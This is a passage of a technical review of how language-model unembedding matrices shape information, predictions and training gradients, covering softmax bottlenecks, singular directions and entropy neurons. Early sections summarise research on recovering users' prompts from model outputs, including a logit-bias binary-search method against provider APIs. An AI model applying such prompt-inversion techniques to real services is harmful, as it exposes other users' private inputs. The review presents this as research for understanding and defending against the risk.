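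Researchers haven't found two texts with the same final state at ordinary precision either. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, in models from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and other families. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. Von Strauss points out about a similar test that such a sample supports injectivity but can't prove it for all prompts.

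Coarser rounding does eventually merge states. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in their own 4-bit test, but they rounded the model's weights, which changes the states without forcing them onto a coarse grid. Von Strauss also gives a simple bound. Rounding to an evenly spaced grid can't merge any two states in a set if the spacing is below the smallest distance between them divided by √d. The smallest distance in the Llama sample is 0.62, so any spacing below about 0.01 keeps its states distinct.

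Random noise doesn't easily hide a prompt either. Bell added noise to single states from middle layers and tested whether an attacker could pick out the right prompt from 50,000 others. None of the 1,536 kinds of noise gave even moderate protection while keeping the model's predictions moderately accurate.

These tests all concern hidden states, but Morris and colleagues tested the probabilities. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the next-token probabilities at 16-bit precision. Some bits differed far from the replaced word, even where the overall change in the prediction had become negligible. Most of the remaining difference was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Solving for the hidden state is more sensitive to rounding errors than detecting a difference, because inverting A magnifies those errors along directions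 that only weakly affect the output.

### Truncated output and sampled text

A provider that returns only the five highest probabilities gives the user four log ratios, and so four equations for the hidden state's 4,096 unknowns. These may be enough to recover a single property of the prompt, but the state itself can't be recovered from one such response. The inverter of Morris and colleagues also did poorly until it received almost the entire distribution. This was partly a weakness of that inverter, since Nazir and colleagues later succeeded with the probabilities of about an eighth of the tokens.

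Users may still be able to get the missing values, because some providers let them add a bias to the logit of any token. The smallest bias that makes a token the model's top choice equals the gap between its logit and the highest logit, and a user can find it by binary search. Morris and colleagues did this for every token in the vocabulary. However, d + 1 tokens are enough by the log-ratio theorem, so the number for GPT-3.5 Turbo falls from 100,277 to around 4,600. A provider can block this method by removing the bias option, and Nazir and colleagues note that some have done so.

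Text alone reveals less, but still a good deal. When Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on sampled answers instead of probabilities, it got no prompt exactly right, but its guesses scored 65% on token overlap. The later text-only method in the table exactly recovered 21% of prompts of the same kind. It uses around 64 answers per prompt, according to *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026). Together, those answers provide much more information about the underlying probabilities than a single answer does.

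Suhail and colleagues start from the text of a single answer. They train a model from scratch on reversed text, so that it predicts the previous token instead of the next and can generate backwards from an answer to a prompt. Sampling from this model gives several different prompts for the same answer, and each leads the original model to respond similarly. It may be impossible to tell from the text alone which of them the user typed, even if each prompt produced different hidden states.

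### Present, but hard to find or unused

Even when a state belongs to only one prompt, finding that prompt can take a lot of computation. Słowikowski and Majewski tested their search method on GPT-2 small, again with the states at every position. In its fastest setting, it recovered 35% of ten-token web texts exactly. With more steps and more candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5% of the same kind of text. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

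The same distinction explains an apparent conflict with Kim's probes, which could barely identify the previous token from the last layer of a 12-layer transformer. If the injectivity theorem applies to that model, two prompts that differ only in the previous token still have different final states, but the difference is in a form that a small classifier can't detect. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". That is right in exact arithmetic, but by that standard almost no information would count as missing.

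Injectivity also doesn't show what a model has learned, because the theorem holds for random weights. Even an untrained network that produces nonsense gives every prompt its own state, so injectivity can't show that a trained model tracks a fact in the prompt, let alone that it uses the fact to choose a word. The synonym experiment is a small example from a trained model, in which traces of the old wording remained in the probabilities but had almost no effect on the prediction.

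Bell's measurements suggest that the distance between two states is also a poor guide to what matters for the prediction. In the middle layers of ten models, Bell estimated the 128 directions in which small changes affect the next token most. These directions accounted for about as much of the distance between different prompts' states as 128 random directions would. Surprisingly, deleting them from Mistral-7B's state hardly changed its predictions, while keeping only them ruined the predictions. The pattern was reversed in the GPT-2 models, and for the largest models Bell estimated the directions from only 200 samples, too few for a stable result. Researchers have to change parts of a state and see what happens to the output to find out which parts a model uses.

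## What limited rank does restrict: possible outputs and training signals

An unembedding matrix can preserve all the information in the normalized final hidden state and still be unable to produce every possible list of logits, because all V logits depend on the same d numbers. People sometimes mistake this limit on the output for a loss of information.

If the state has a single entry u and three tokens have rows 1, 0 and −1 in W, their logits are u, 0 and −u. Then log(p₁/p₂) = u, so the probabilities determine the state exactly. But p₁ × p₃ = p₂² for every u, so no state can give the probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16 and 0.2² is 0.04.

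### The softmax bottleneck

A different matrix, with rows 1, 0 and 1, gives exactly 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 when u = log 2, but it always gives tokens 1 and 3 equal probability. A model has to use the same matrix for every context. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) worked out when one matrix can produce the required distribution in every context.

Let A be a matrix with one row per context and one column per token, whose entries are the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities. Let H be the matrix whose rows are the model's final hidden states for the same contexts. The model's logits are then HWᵀ, which has rank at most d. The softmax ignores any constant added to a row, so the predicted probabilities are correct for every context exactly when HWᵀ equals A plus some constant in each row. Adding those constants changes the rank by at most one. If d < rank(A)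 − 1, the predictions must be wrong for at least one context, however powerful the model's layers are.

Suppose there are three contexts, and each gives probability 1/2 to a different token and 1/4 to the other two. In units of log 2, the rows of A are (−1,−2,−2), (−2,−1,−2) and (−2,−2,−1). This matrix has rank 3, so a width of 1 is too small. A width of 2 is enough, because adding 5/3 to every entry makes each row sum to zero, which lowers the rank to 2.

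Yang and colleagues suspected that A has a very high rank for natural language, perhaps as high as the vocabulary size, partly because predictions depend on context in subtle ways. For example, "North" often precedes "Korea" in world news but rarely in a textbook on American history. Models at the time had widths of a few hundred. Yang and colleagues removed the resulting rank limit by building a model that averages several softmax distributions. On Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, it lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

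More recent evidence suggests that the rank limit explains little of the error in wider models. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took about 84,000 strings from the Pythia models' training data and counted which tokens followed each one. Izzo then fitted a logit matrix of rank 2,560, the width of Pythia-2.8B, to these distributions, choosing the hidden states freely instead of computing them with a transformer. The matrix matched the distributions far more closely than any Pythia model did, including the one with 12 billion parameters. The comparison favors the matrix, which had to match only 84,000 distributions, while the models made about 300 billion predictions in training. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for a much larger sample.

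### Tokens that can never rank first

In the toy model with rows 1, 0 and −1, token 2 can never be the single most likely token. Token 1 is most likely when u is positive, token 3 is most likely when u is negative, and all three tie when u = 0. The same thing happens at any width if a token's row lies inside the region enclosed by the other rows, as 0 lies between −1 and 1. Greedy decoding never produces such a token, although random sampling still can.

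In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for tokens that can never be the top prediction. They found none in the seven language models, which included GPT-2, and some in 13 of the 143 translation models. Most of the affected tokens were stray characters or rare word fragments. If the unembedding rows are random, a width of about 30 is enough for any of 10,000 tokens to be the top prediction, and current models have widths in the thousands. The limit on complete rankings is much stricter. With four tokens and a width of 2, for example, only 12 of the 24 possible orders can occur.

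*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that even a model of width 2 can give the most likely token in every context its correct probability. If the tokens' rows lie at different points on a circle and the state points along the desired token's row, lengthening the state raises that token's probability from 1/V toward 1. This would be useless in practice, because 100,000 evenly spaced tokens would be so close together that a probability of 99% would require a state about 2.7 billion units long.

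Sampling also depends on the probabilities of tokens other than the most likely one. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, derive bounds showing that even a random unembedding matrix can give accurate probabilities for the top m tokens, for fairly large m. Their tests on random and trained matrices support this. They also prove that any trained matrix can specify only a limited number of probabilities, but this limit mostly affects tokens that the model would rarely choose.

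### Low rank across whole continuations

The rank limit of d applies to predictions one token ahead. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) studies a larger matrix, with a row for each prompt and a block of columns for each possible continuation. Each block holds the logits for the token that would follow the prompt and that continuation. Each block has rank at most d, but different blocks could depend on different features of the prompt, so the unembedding doesn't force the whole matrix to have low rank.

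Trained models are nevertheless close to low rank. Golowich and colleagues used up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, and kept 50 likely tokens per continuation. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^−0.536 in OLMo-7b and to i^−0.374 in an untrained OLMo-1b, so the structure comes from training.

The difference matters because when the exponent is above 0.5, the sum of the squared singular values stays finite as the matrix grows, so a fixed rank can reach any given relative accuracy however many prompts there are. Below 0.5, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix. "Low rank" here means that the necessary rank stops growing, though it can still be very large. The exponent 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If this power law held exactly for an infinitely large matrix, capturing half of the squared total would take about 9,000 directions, and capturing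 90% would take about 40 trillion.

Even so, a rough approximation is good enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues expressed one prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows of unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts. They generated a continuation of the first prompt by querying OLMo-1b only on the other prompts. Over 15 tokens, the KL divergence between these predictions and the model's own totaled 4.95 (identical distributions would give zero), compared with 6.55 for an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

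The formal definition in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) requires a low-rank matrix to match the logits on average over text the model is likely to produce, so the match can be poor for individual prompts.

### What training sends back through the matrix

During training, gradients pass backward through the unembedding matrix W. After each prediction, the training algorithm computes the logit gradient g, a list of V numbers showing how the loss would change with each logit. Each token's entry is its predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the correct token. The algorithm then multiplies g by the transposed matrix, and the transformer layers receive only the product Wᵀg, which has d entries.

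The null space of Wᵀ has at least V − d dimensions. For Llama-3.1-8B, V − d is 128,256 − 4,096 = 124,160, or about 97% of the V dimensions. Wᵀ maps any part of the logit gradient g in this space to zero, so that part never reaches the model's layers.

The parts of g that Wᵀ removes are perpendicular to every logit change that a change in the state could cause. Wᵀg is therefore still the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the state. It omits only information about logit changes that the layers could not produce with the current W.

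The first toy matrix from the background, with rows (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), shows that the size of the omitted part may matter little. For the state (2,1), the probabilities are about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If token 1 is correct, g is (−0.76, 0.09, 0.67), and the omitted part is 76% as long as g. Yet this model can produce any distribution with nonzero probabilities for all three tokens, and gradient descent on the state can find the best one.

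Godey and Artzi measured the vanishing part in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models on 10,000 web documents and found that it was about 95% to 99% as long as g. The vanishing and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of g, and the surviving part is about 14% to 31% as long as g. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, says that only 1% to 5% gets through, but that doesn't follow from these measurements. The 14% to 31% range fits the cosine similarity between g and its surviving part, which Godey and Artzi found was mostly 0.1 to 0.3. With Llama-3.1-8B's dimensions, a vector pointing in a random direction would keep about 18% of its length.

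A better-chosen matrix could pass on more of the gradient. For Pythia-1B, Godey and Artzi found that fewer than 1,000 directions could reproduce 70% of the logit gradients of a batch, although reproducing 99.9% took up to 30,000 directions. W evidently isn't aligned with the main directions, perhaps because it also has to produce good predictions.

### Does this slow learning?

Godey and Artzi argue that the compression makes training much less efficient. They trained eight models of about two billion parameters with the same 4,096-wide transformer layers, but restricted the rank of the unembedding to values from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model took 700 million tokens to match the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion, a 16-fold speedup. The effect was small at the top of the range, where going from rank 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

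This experiment restricts both the model's possible outputs and its training signal, so it can't show which restriction made the model worse. Murugan separated the two in much smaller models by reducing only the rank of the gradient sent to the layers, leaving the logits and the updates to W unchanged. The table shows how much each restriction raised the validation loss, averaged over five runs.

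| Model | Rank kept | Gradient to the layers restricted | Whole unembedding restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, width 32 | 16 | +0.063 | +0.144 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 8 | +0.080 | +0.183 |
| Byte-level, width 32 | 4 | +0.202 | +0.293 |
| 8,192 tokens, width 96 | 48 | +0.059 | +0.180 |

The gradient restriction alone accounts for between a third and about 70% of the damage, so the 16-fold figure probably overstates the effect of the training signal. But Murugan's larger model has only 2.26 million parameters, and the proportions may differ at two billion parameters. Removing directions that normally reach the layers also can't show whether the layers would benefit from directions that never reach them.

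Murugan also points out that the vanishing part of g, although lost to the layers, still trains W itself. The update to W uses all of g, multiplied by the state, so it changes which directions can get through at later steps. When Murugan removed the vanishing part from this update in the byte-level model, the loss rose by 0.63, more than in any of the rank experiments.

The other main experiment uses SpamLang, an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one symbol. A transformer with a width of 576 learned it easily with small vocabularies, but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate that Godey and Artzi tried. They attribute the failure to the gradient, since weights that solve the task exist. They count about 300 occurrences of each symbol in training, but these come in sequences of 64 identical tokens, so each symbol appeared in only about five sequences. In a related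 task, Murugan kept the total number of tokens fixed and found that accuracy fell from 100% with single-token sequences to 27% with sequences of 64. The transformer may therefore have failed because it had too few independent examples. But Murugan used a simpler model and a fixed shuffled mapping instead of copying, so the result doesn't establish why the transformer failed.

Murugan also added thousands of output tokens that were never correct, and the loss hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the bottleneck, because a model can quickly learn to give such tokens almost no probability, after which they contribute almost nothing to g.

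The best evidence that the bottleneck is harmful comes from adding a second route for the gradient. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) adds an output component that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text. Its gradient passes through a matrix with one row per earlier position instead of one per vocabulary token, so much less of it is lost. Models with 1.7 billion parameters reached standard models' final loss 1.25 times faster with full attention, and twice as fast when attention covered only the last 256 tokens. Predictions also improved for tokens that the models didn't copy.

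Most of the benefit disappeared when Godey and Artzi blocked the gradient from the new component to the layers. Byte-level models, whose vocabulary is smaller than their width, didn't benefit. A gradient bottleneck would explain both results, but so might other causes. Blocking the gradient also stops the layers from learning to support copying, and copying single bytes may be less useful than copying words. A cleaner test would leave the model's predictions unchanged and give the layers a better training signal. Neither Murugan nor Godey and Artzi have managed this, and none of the alternative signals they tried reliably beat ordinary training.

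## Small singular values and their effect on the predicted word

Moving the normalized final hidden state along a direction with a small singular value hardly changes the logits, but it can still affect the prediction of the next word. Xu tested this at the last layer of ten models, using the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. A change along these directions moved the logits less than a random change of the same length, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

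This can happen because most logits don't affect a given prediction. With the toy matrix whose rows are (1,0), (0,0.01) and (1,0.01), the state (20,1) gives logits of 20, 0.01 and 20.01, so tokens 1 and 3 share almost all the probability. Lowering the state's first entry by 2 moves the logits a distance of 2.8, but the logits of tokens 1 and 3 fall equally, so token 3 remains the most likely. Lowering the second entry by 2 instead moves the logits only 0.028, a hundredth as far, but makes token 1 the most likely.

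### Logit distance, KL divergence and the Fisher term

Let δz be the list of changes in the logits, centred by subtracting their average. Xu measures how far the logits move by the logit distance, D, which is the sum of the squared entries of δz. The change in the prediction is the KL divergence between the old probabilities p and the new ones p′,

K = Σ pₜ log(pₜ / p′ₜ).

It is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two distributions move apart. For small changes, K is close to the Fisher term,

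F = ½ Var_p(δz),

which is half the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability.

Suppose a model has read "She poured the milk into the" and gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.1 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.1 gives D = 0.02 and F = 0.005. The new probabilities are about 55% and 45%, and the exact K is 0.00499. Making the same changes to two tokens with a probability of one in a million each also gives D = 0.02, but F is 0.00000001. Raising both "cup" and "glass" by 0.1 gives D of almost exactly 0.02, but F is zero because their probabilities stay at one half.

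Both measures are sums over pairs of tokens:

D = (1/V) Σ (δzₜ − δzₛ)² and F = ½ Σ pₜ pₛ (δzₜ − δzₛ)²,

where each sum runs over all pairs t, s. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary has about 8.2 billion pairs. D weights them all equally, and nearly all of them involve tokens with almost no chance of appearing. F weights each pair by the product of its probabilities, so in practice only the few likely tokens count.

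### What happened when Xu changed the state

Xu used the same ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen3 models as for the spectra, with 70 million to about 8 billion parameters. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web passages of 128 tokens and took the final hidden state at the last token. Xu used the average over 512 of these passages as a replacement value and the other 1,024 passages as the test set.

For each test passage, Xu took the part of the state that lies along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with the average for those directions. This removed whatever distinguished the passage from others in that part of the state and left the rest unchanged. Xu then did the same in eight random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, and rescaled each change to the length of the original one.

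The rescaling addresses an objection to Cancedda's earlier finding that removing the weakly read directions after the last layers of LLaMA-2 raises the loss more than removing equally many random ones. The loss could have risen more because the change was bigger, since final hidden states vary a lot along the weakly read directions. In eight of Xu's ten models, the replacement had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of an unscaled random one.

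These changes moved the logits only 9% to 29% as far as random changes of the same length, but they changed the prediction several times as much in every model, for example 3.5 and 4.1 times as much in the two Qwen3 models. The most likely token changed in 25% to 48% of passages, compared with 10% to 29% under random changes. The share of next tokens that the model ranked first fell by 3 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 under random changes.

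Replacing the lowest 5% raised the average loss by 0.17 to 1.23, which means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by 16% to 71%. That average hides a very uneven distribution. Call a passage's excess loss the amount by which this replacement raises its loss beyond what the random changes do. The median excess was between −0.13 and 0.02, so a typical passage suffered no more than under a random change. The tenth of passages with the largest excess accounted for 63% to 115% of the total. (A figure above 100% is possible because the excess was negative in many other passages, where the change happened to favor the word that came next.)

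The finding therefore concerns a minority of predictions, in which these directions matter a great deal. Xu repeated the comparison after 8 and 32 tokens, on computer code, and in two instruction-tuned models. The results agreed in 55 of 56 combinations of model, text and position. The exception was Qwen3-8B after 8 tokens of code.

Changing the state also changes its length, and therefore the factor by which the final normalization divides it. Xu held that factor fixed to isolate the direct effect on the logits. The excess remained when Xu let the factor vary, as it does in a running model. It also remained when Xu removed the 16 entries of the state with the largest values or the most variation, which might otherwise have dominated the result. Taking the directions from the raw matrix instead of the folded and centred one eliminated the effect only in the smallest Pythia model.

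### The consequence spectrum

To see where the effect begins, Xu sorted the directions by singular value and divided them into twenty bands of equal size. For each band b, the consequence spectrum is

C_b = (ΣF / ΣD for the band) / (ΣF / ΣD for random changes),

where the sums run over the test passages. A value of 1 means that the band changes the prediction as much per unit of logit distance as random directions do.

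C_b stayed within about a factor of two of 1 over most of the spectrum. It rose steeply over the last few bands and was highest for the lowest 5% in every model, where it ranged from 12 to 38 in one set of runs.

A high value here is not an automatic result of dividing by a small number. Moving the state by ε along the singular direction vᵢ changes the logits by εσᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is again the pattern over the vocabulary. Then D = ε²σᵢ² and F = ½ε²σᵢ² Var_p(aᵢ), so

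F / D = ½ Var_p(aᵢ).

The singular value cancels, and the ratio depends only on how differently the pattern affects the likely tokens.

The total effect of a direction still depends on σᵢ. For changes of a given length, the Fisher term was above random at both ends of the spectrum and lowest in the middle. In nine of the ten models, replacing the top 5% of directions raised the loss by at least as much as replacing the lowest 5%. Replacing the top directions raises the loss because it changes the logits by a large amount, while the lowest directions affect the loss because they change logits that matter to the prediction.

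### Why likely words differ along weakly read directions

With centred logits, σᵢ² is the sum of the squares of all tokens' entries along vᵢ, with every token weighted equally. Suppose 500 common words have entries of +1 or −1 along one direction and all other tokens have 0, so the sum is 500. Along another direction, each of 128,256 tokens has an entry of +0.1 or −0.1, so the sum is about 1,283. The first direction has the smaller singular value, although it separates the common words ten times as strongly.

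In the toy matrix, tokens 1 and 3 differ almost entirely along the weakly read direction, while tokens 1 and 2 hardly differ along it. Xu checked whether real matrices resemble this example by measuring the contrast between a passage's two most likely tokens. If w₁ and w₂ are the tokens' rows in the matrix, the log odds between them depend on the state only through its dot product with w₁ − w₂. The contrast share of a band is the fraction of the squared length of w₁ − w₂ that lies within it. If w₁ − w₂ pointed in a random direction, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values would have an expected share of 5%.

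The share in the lowest 5% of directions was several times 5% for the two leading candidates, but below 5% for two tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. Most of this gap comes from word frequency. When Xu drew pairs in proportion to how often the model predicts each token, their share was 7 to 11 times that of random pairs. The actual candidates for a passage had 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of these frequency-matched pairs. So these directions mainly distinguish common words from each other, and they distinguish the candidates in a particular context somewhat more. Just 126 of the 10,240 candidate pairs were variants of the same word, differing only in capitalization, a leading space or an ending.

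The contrast share also helps to identify the passages where the loss increases. A change δu within a band can move the log odds of the two candidates by at most the length of δu times the length of the part of w₁ − w₂ inside the band. When Xu sorted the passages into tenths by contrast share, the average excess loss was near zero or negative in the tenths with shares below 5% and rose only above that level.

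Xu also split the excess KL divergence into three parts.

| Where the probability moved | Share of the excess |
|---|---|
| Between the two leading candidates and all other tokens | 44% to 64% |
| Between the two leading candidates | 27% to 51% |
| Among all other tokens | 1% to 15% |

In most models, then, less than half of the effect comes from weak directions changing the balance between the two most likely words, such as "cup" and "glass". More often, both words became more likely or less likely together, relative to all the others. In Qwen3-8B, changes in the balance between the top two words made up no larger a fraction of the total effect than they did under random changes, within the margin of error.

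### Transplants and temperature

If a state's component along the weakly read directions helps to choose between candidate tokens, transplanting that component into another state should shift the second state's choice toward the first's. Xu tested this with pairs of passages in which the top token of one (the donor) was the second choice of the other (the recipient), transplanting the donor's component into the recipient. In nine models, this closed a median of 15% to 54% of the gap between the two passages' log odds, beyond what random transplants of equal length achieved. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 13%, with a 95% interval of −1% to 27%, so the effect is not established in that model.

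Transplants from randomly chosen donors closed none of the gap in any model. Xu attributes this to the donors' own predictions, which gave the recipient's candidates almost no probability. The successful transplants had no larger an effect than expected from the contrast shares. They confirm that the geometry works as expected on real states, but they aren't evidence of a separate mechanism for choosing words.

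Varying the temperature is a more informative test. Dividing all logits by a large temperature T before the softmax evens out the probabilities, so all pairs of tokens count almost equally in F and K becomes proportional to D. If the effect depends on a few likely tokens holding most of the probability, it should disappear at high temperatures. Changes along the lowest 5% of directions affected the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes did at T = 0.5, but only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much at T = 8, which matches the ratio of the logit distances.

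It is less clear why training would arrange the matrix this way. In simplified models, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights that rule out implausible tokens, while the weights that set the odds among plausible tokens settle at finite values. If the same happens in real models, the directions that distinguish plausible tokens from each other would have small singular values, which is consistent with Xu's results. The top directions would also separate plausible tokens from implausible ones, but the data do not establish this.

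### Two studies that found little effect

In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same directions. They divide the final hidden state into a "semantic" part, which determines the next token, and a "reasoning" part, which the unembedding filters out. In their derivation, the reasoning part is the null space, but real matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so they use the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values instead. When they removed these directions in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, the tokens the models had chosen by greedy decoding kept their top ranks.

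Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, removed the 5%, 10% and 15% of directions with the smallest singular values from the unembedding matrix of the model Phi-2. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. Its calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right, fluctuated without consistently getting better or worse.

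Neither result contradicts Xu's as directly as it may seem. Joshi and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, such as A, B, C and D, so the odds of "cup" against "glass" did not affect their results. Accuracy would stay the same if the rows for these letters differed little along the weakly read directions. It can also stay about the same when some answers change from right to wrong and a similar number change from wrong to right.

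Xu tested the claim of Hu and colleagues by repeating their removal in Llama-3.1-8B. Xu also used the raw matrix, but ran the test on web text and compared the results with random removals of equal length. The original top token stayed on top in 47% of passages, compared with 68% under random removals. The KL divergence was 4.3 times as large as under random removals.

In the two Qwen3 models, the targeted removal looks slightly less harmful than a random one by how often the top token stays first, but much more harmful by how far that token falls. The directions in question contain 47% and 69% of the state's squared length, so removing them does severe damage, as does a random removal of the same length. The top token stayed first in 15% to 16% of passages after the targeted removal and in 5% to 13% after the random ones. The targeted removal Lowered the original top token to a median rank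 of 3,434 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37,732 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 57 and 1,110 after the random removals.

Xu's retest rules out the raw matrix as the reason the directions looked harmless. The remaining differences are the prompts and the scoring. Hu and colleagues used question-answering prompts and followed tokens that the model had generated. Many of those tokens, such as the second half of a name, may have had no likely alternative. Running the original prompts with random removals of equal length would settle the question, but Xu used only web text.

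Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to detect false answers, and the weakly read directions helped. They trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was wrong, using the state's component along these directions. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of open questions, the detector rated a wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a correct one 89% of the time, compared with 60% when it used singular directions chosen at random.

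This is good evidence that the directions hold information about whether an answer is right. It doesn't show that the unembedding filters that information out, since a full-rank matrix passes all of it to the logits. It also doesn't show that the information is a record of reasoning. Xu found that the same directions separate the leading candidates for the next word, so the detector may partly be picking up how the model scored one answer against another.

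### Compressing the unembedding matrix

Engineers can shrink an unembedding matrix by keeping only its k largest singular directions and storing it as the product of a V × k and a k × d matrix. Dropping 20% of the directions would cut Llama-3.1-8B's matrix from 525 million numbers to about 434 million. No other matrix of rank k has a smaller sum of squared differences from the original's entries. But Xu's findings suggest that dropping the smallest singular values is a poor way to preserve predictions.

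Xu removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the directions, replaced the removed component with its average and did not retrain the models. At all three levels and in all ten models, removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random directions. At 20%, the difference ranged from 0.11 to 1.24.

Xu then ranked the same singular directions by the Fisher term that their removal should cause,

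κᵢ = average of ½ σᵢ² cᵢ² Var_p(aᵢ),

where cᵢ is how far a passage's state lies from the average along vᵢ. This score is low if the direction has a small singular value, if states hardly vary along it, or if it treats the likely tokens alike. Dropping the 20% of directions with the lowest scores raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 less than random removal did. The two rankings chose very different directions, with at most 27% in common.

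Another method did even better in most models without using the probabilities. It adapts SVD-LLM, an existing compression technique, and minimizes the error in the logits on real text rather than in the matrix. It can also remove mixtures of singular directions. At the 20% level, about half to two thirds of what it removed lay within the lowest 20% of singular directions. Much of the weakly read part of the state is therefore dispensable, but ranking by singular value alone is a mistake because it ignores which parts the states use.

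Compressing a model's other weights has produced similar results. In *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026), one method reproduced the weights of Pythia-1.4B 37% more accurately than SVD-LLM but gave a perplexity 3.2 times as high. The error in each layer's output on real text tracked the damage much better than the error in the weights did. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026), which selects components by their estimated effect on the loss, reports better perplexity and accuracy than its baselines.

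*GroupReduce* (2018) had already given common words more weight. It divided the vocabulary into groups and used higher-rank approximations for groups of frequent words. This reduced the embedding memory of one small model by a factor of five, compared with a factor of two for an ordinary low-rank approximation.

### When removing these directions helps

The usefulness of a direction also depends on the task. Many search systems turn each text into a single vector and compare the vectors to find texts with similar meanings. A language model's final hidden states can serve as these vectors, but they work poorly without further training. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, trace part of the problem to common words. When they applied a Llama model's unembedding to the model's vector for a paragraph about interpreting GPT,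 the top tokens included "the", "a", "in" and "that".

To find the directions responsible, they estimated the hidden state that would produce every token at its usual frequency. They then removed one singular direction at a time from this state and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. Removing the directions with the largest and smallest singular values changed these logits the most, so their method, EmbedFilter, keeps only the directions in between. After filtering, the top tokens for the same paragraph included "activations", "viewpoints" and "representations".

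The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-0.5B on 49 tasks, including search, clustering and judging similarity. Each filtered version removes half of the vector's dimensions.

| What the filter removes | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.1 |
| Half of the vector's entries, at random | 49.3 |
| The half with the largest singular values | 47.5 |
| The middle half | 47.1 |
| The half with the smallest singular values | 53.2 |
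| Both ends of the spectrum (EmbedFilter) | 54.6 |

Removing the weakly read half of the directions improved the vectors by three points, even though that half includes directions very important for predicting the next word. Wu and colleagues removed far more than Xu's 5%, so the gain may come partly from other directions. Still, the two findings are consistent. Both link the smallest singular values to common words. A model constantly has to choose between common words when it writes, but a search system gains little from distinguishing them because texts on any subject contain the same ones.

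## Neurons that change confidence without favouring any word

A few neurons in a model's last layers make its predictions more or less confident while hardly changing which words are most likely. They write almost entirely into weakly read directions, so they have little direct effect on the logits. Instead, they lengthen the final hidden state, so the final normalization divides it by a larger number and draws all the logits closer together. Xu held this number fixed to isolate the direct effect of weakly read directions, but these neurons work mainly by changing the divisor.

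A neuron here is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. It computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream, then multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by that number and adds the result to the stream. Researchers call the neurons in this section entropy neurons, after the entropy of the prediction, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

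### How a longer state lowers confidence

Suppose the unembedding uses only one part of the final hidden state. That part has length 10, the rest is zero, and normalization rescales every state to length 10. Two tokens hold nearly all the probability, and their logits differ by 4, so the more likely one has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−4)) = 0.982.

Now a neuron adds an ignored part of length 10, perpendicular to the visible part, so the total length becomes √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. Normalization shrinks the state back to length 10, which multiplies the visible part by 10/14.1 = 0.707. The gap between the logits falls from 4 to 2.83, and the leading token's probability falls from 0.982 to 0.944. The order of the tokens stays the same because normalization scales every logit by the same factor.

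Wendler (2024), in *Confidence regulation using null-space of output embeddings*, gives the general rule. If t lies in the null space of W, then

W(r + t) / ‖r + t‖ = Wr / ‖r + t‖,

where ‖r + t‖ is the length of the new state. Adding t therefore has the same effect as raising the temperature. With a visible part of length a and an ignored part of length b, the temperature is √(1 + (b/a)²) times what it would be without the ignored part, or 1.41 times in the example.

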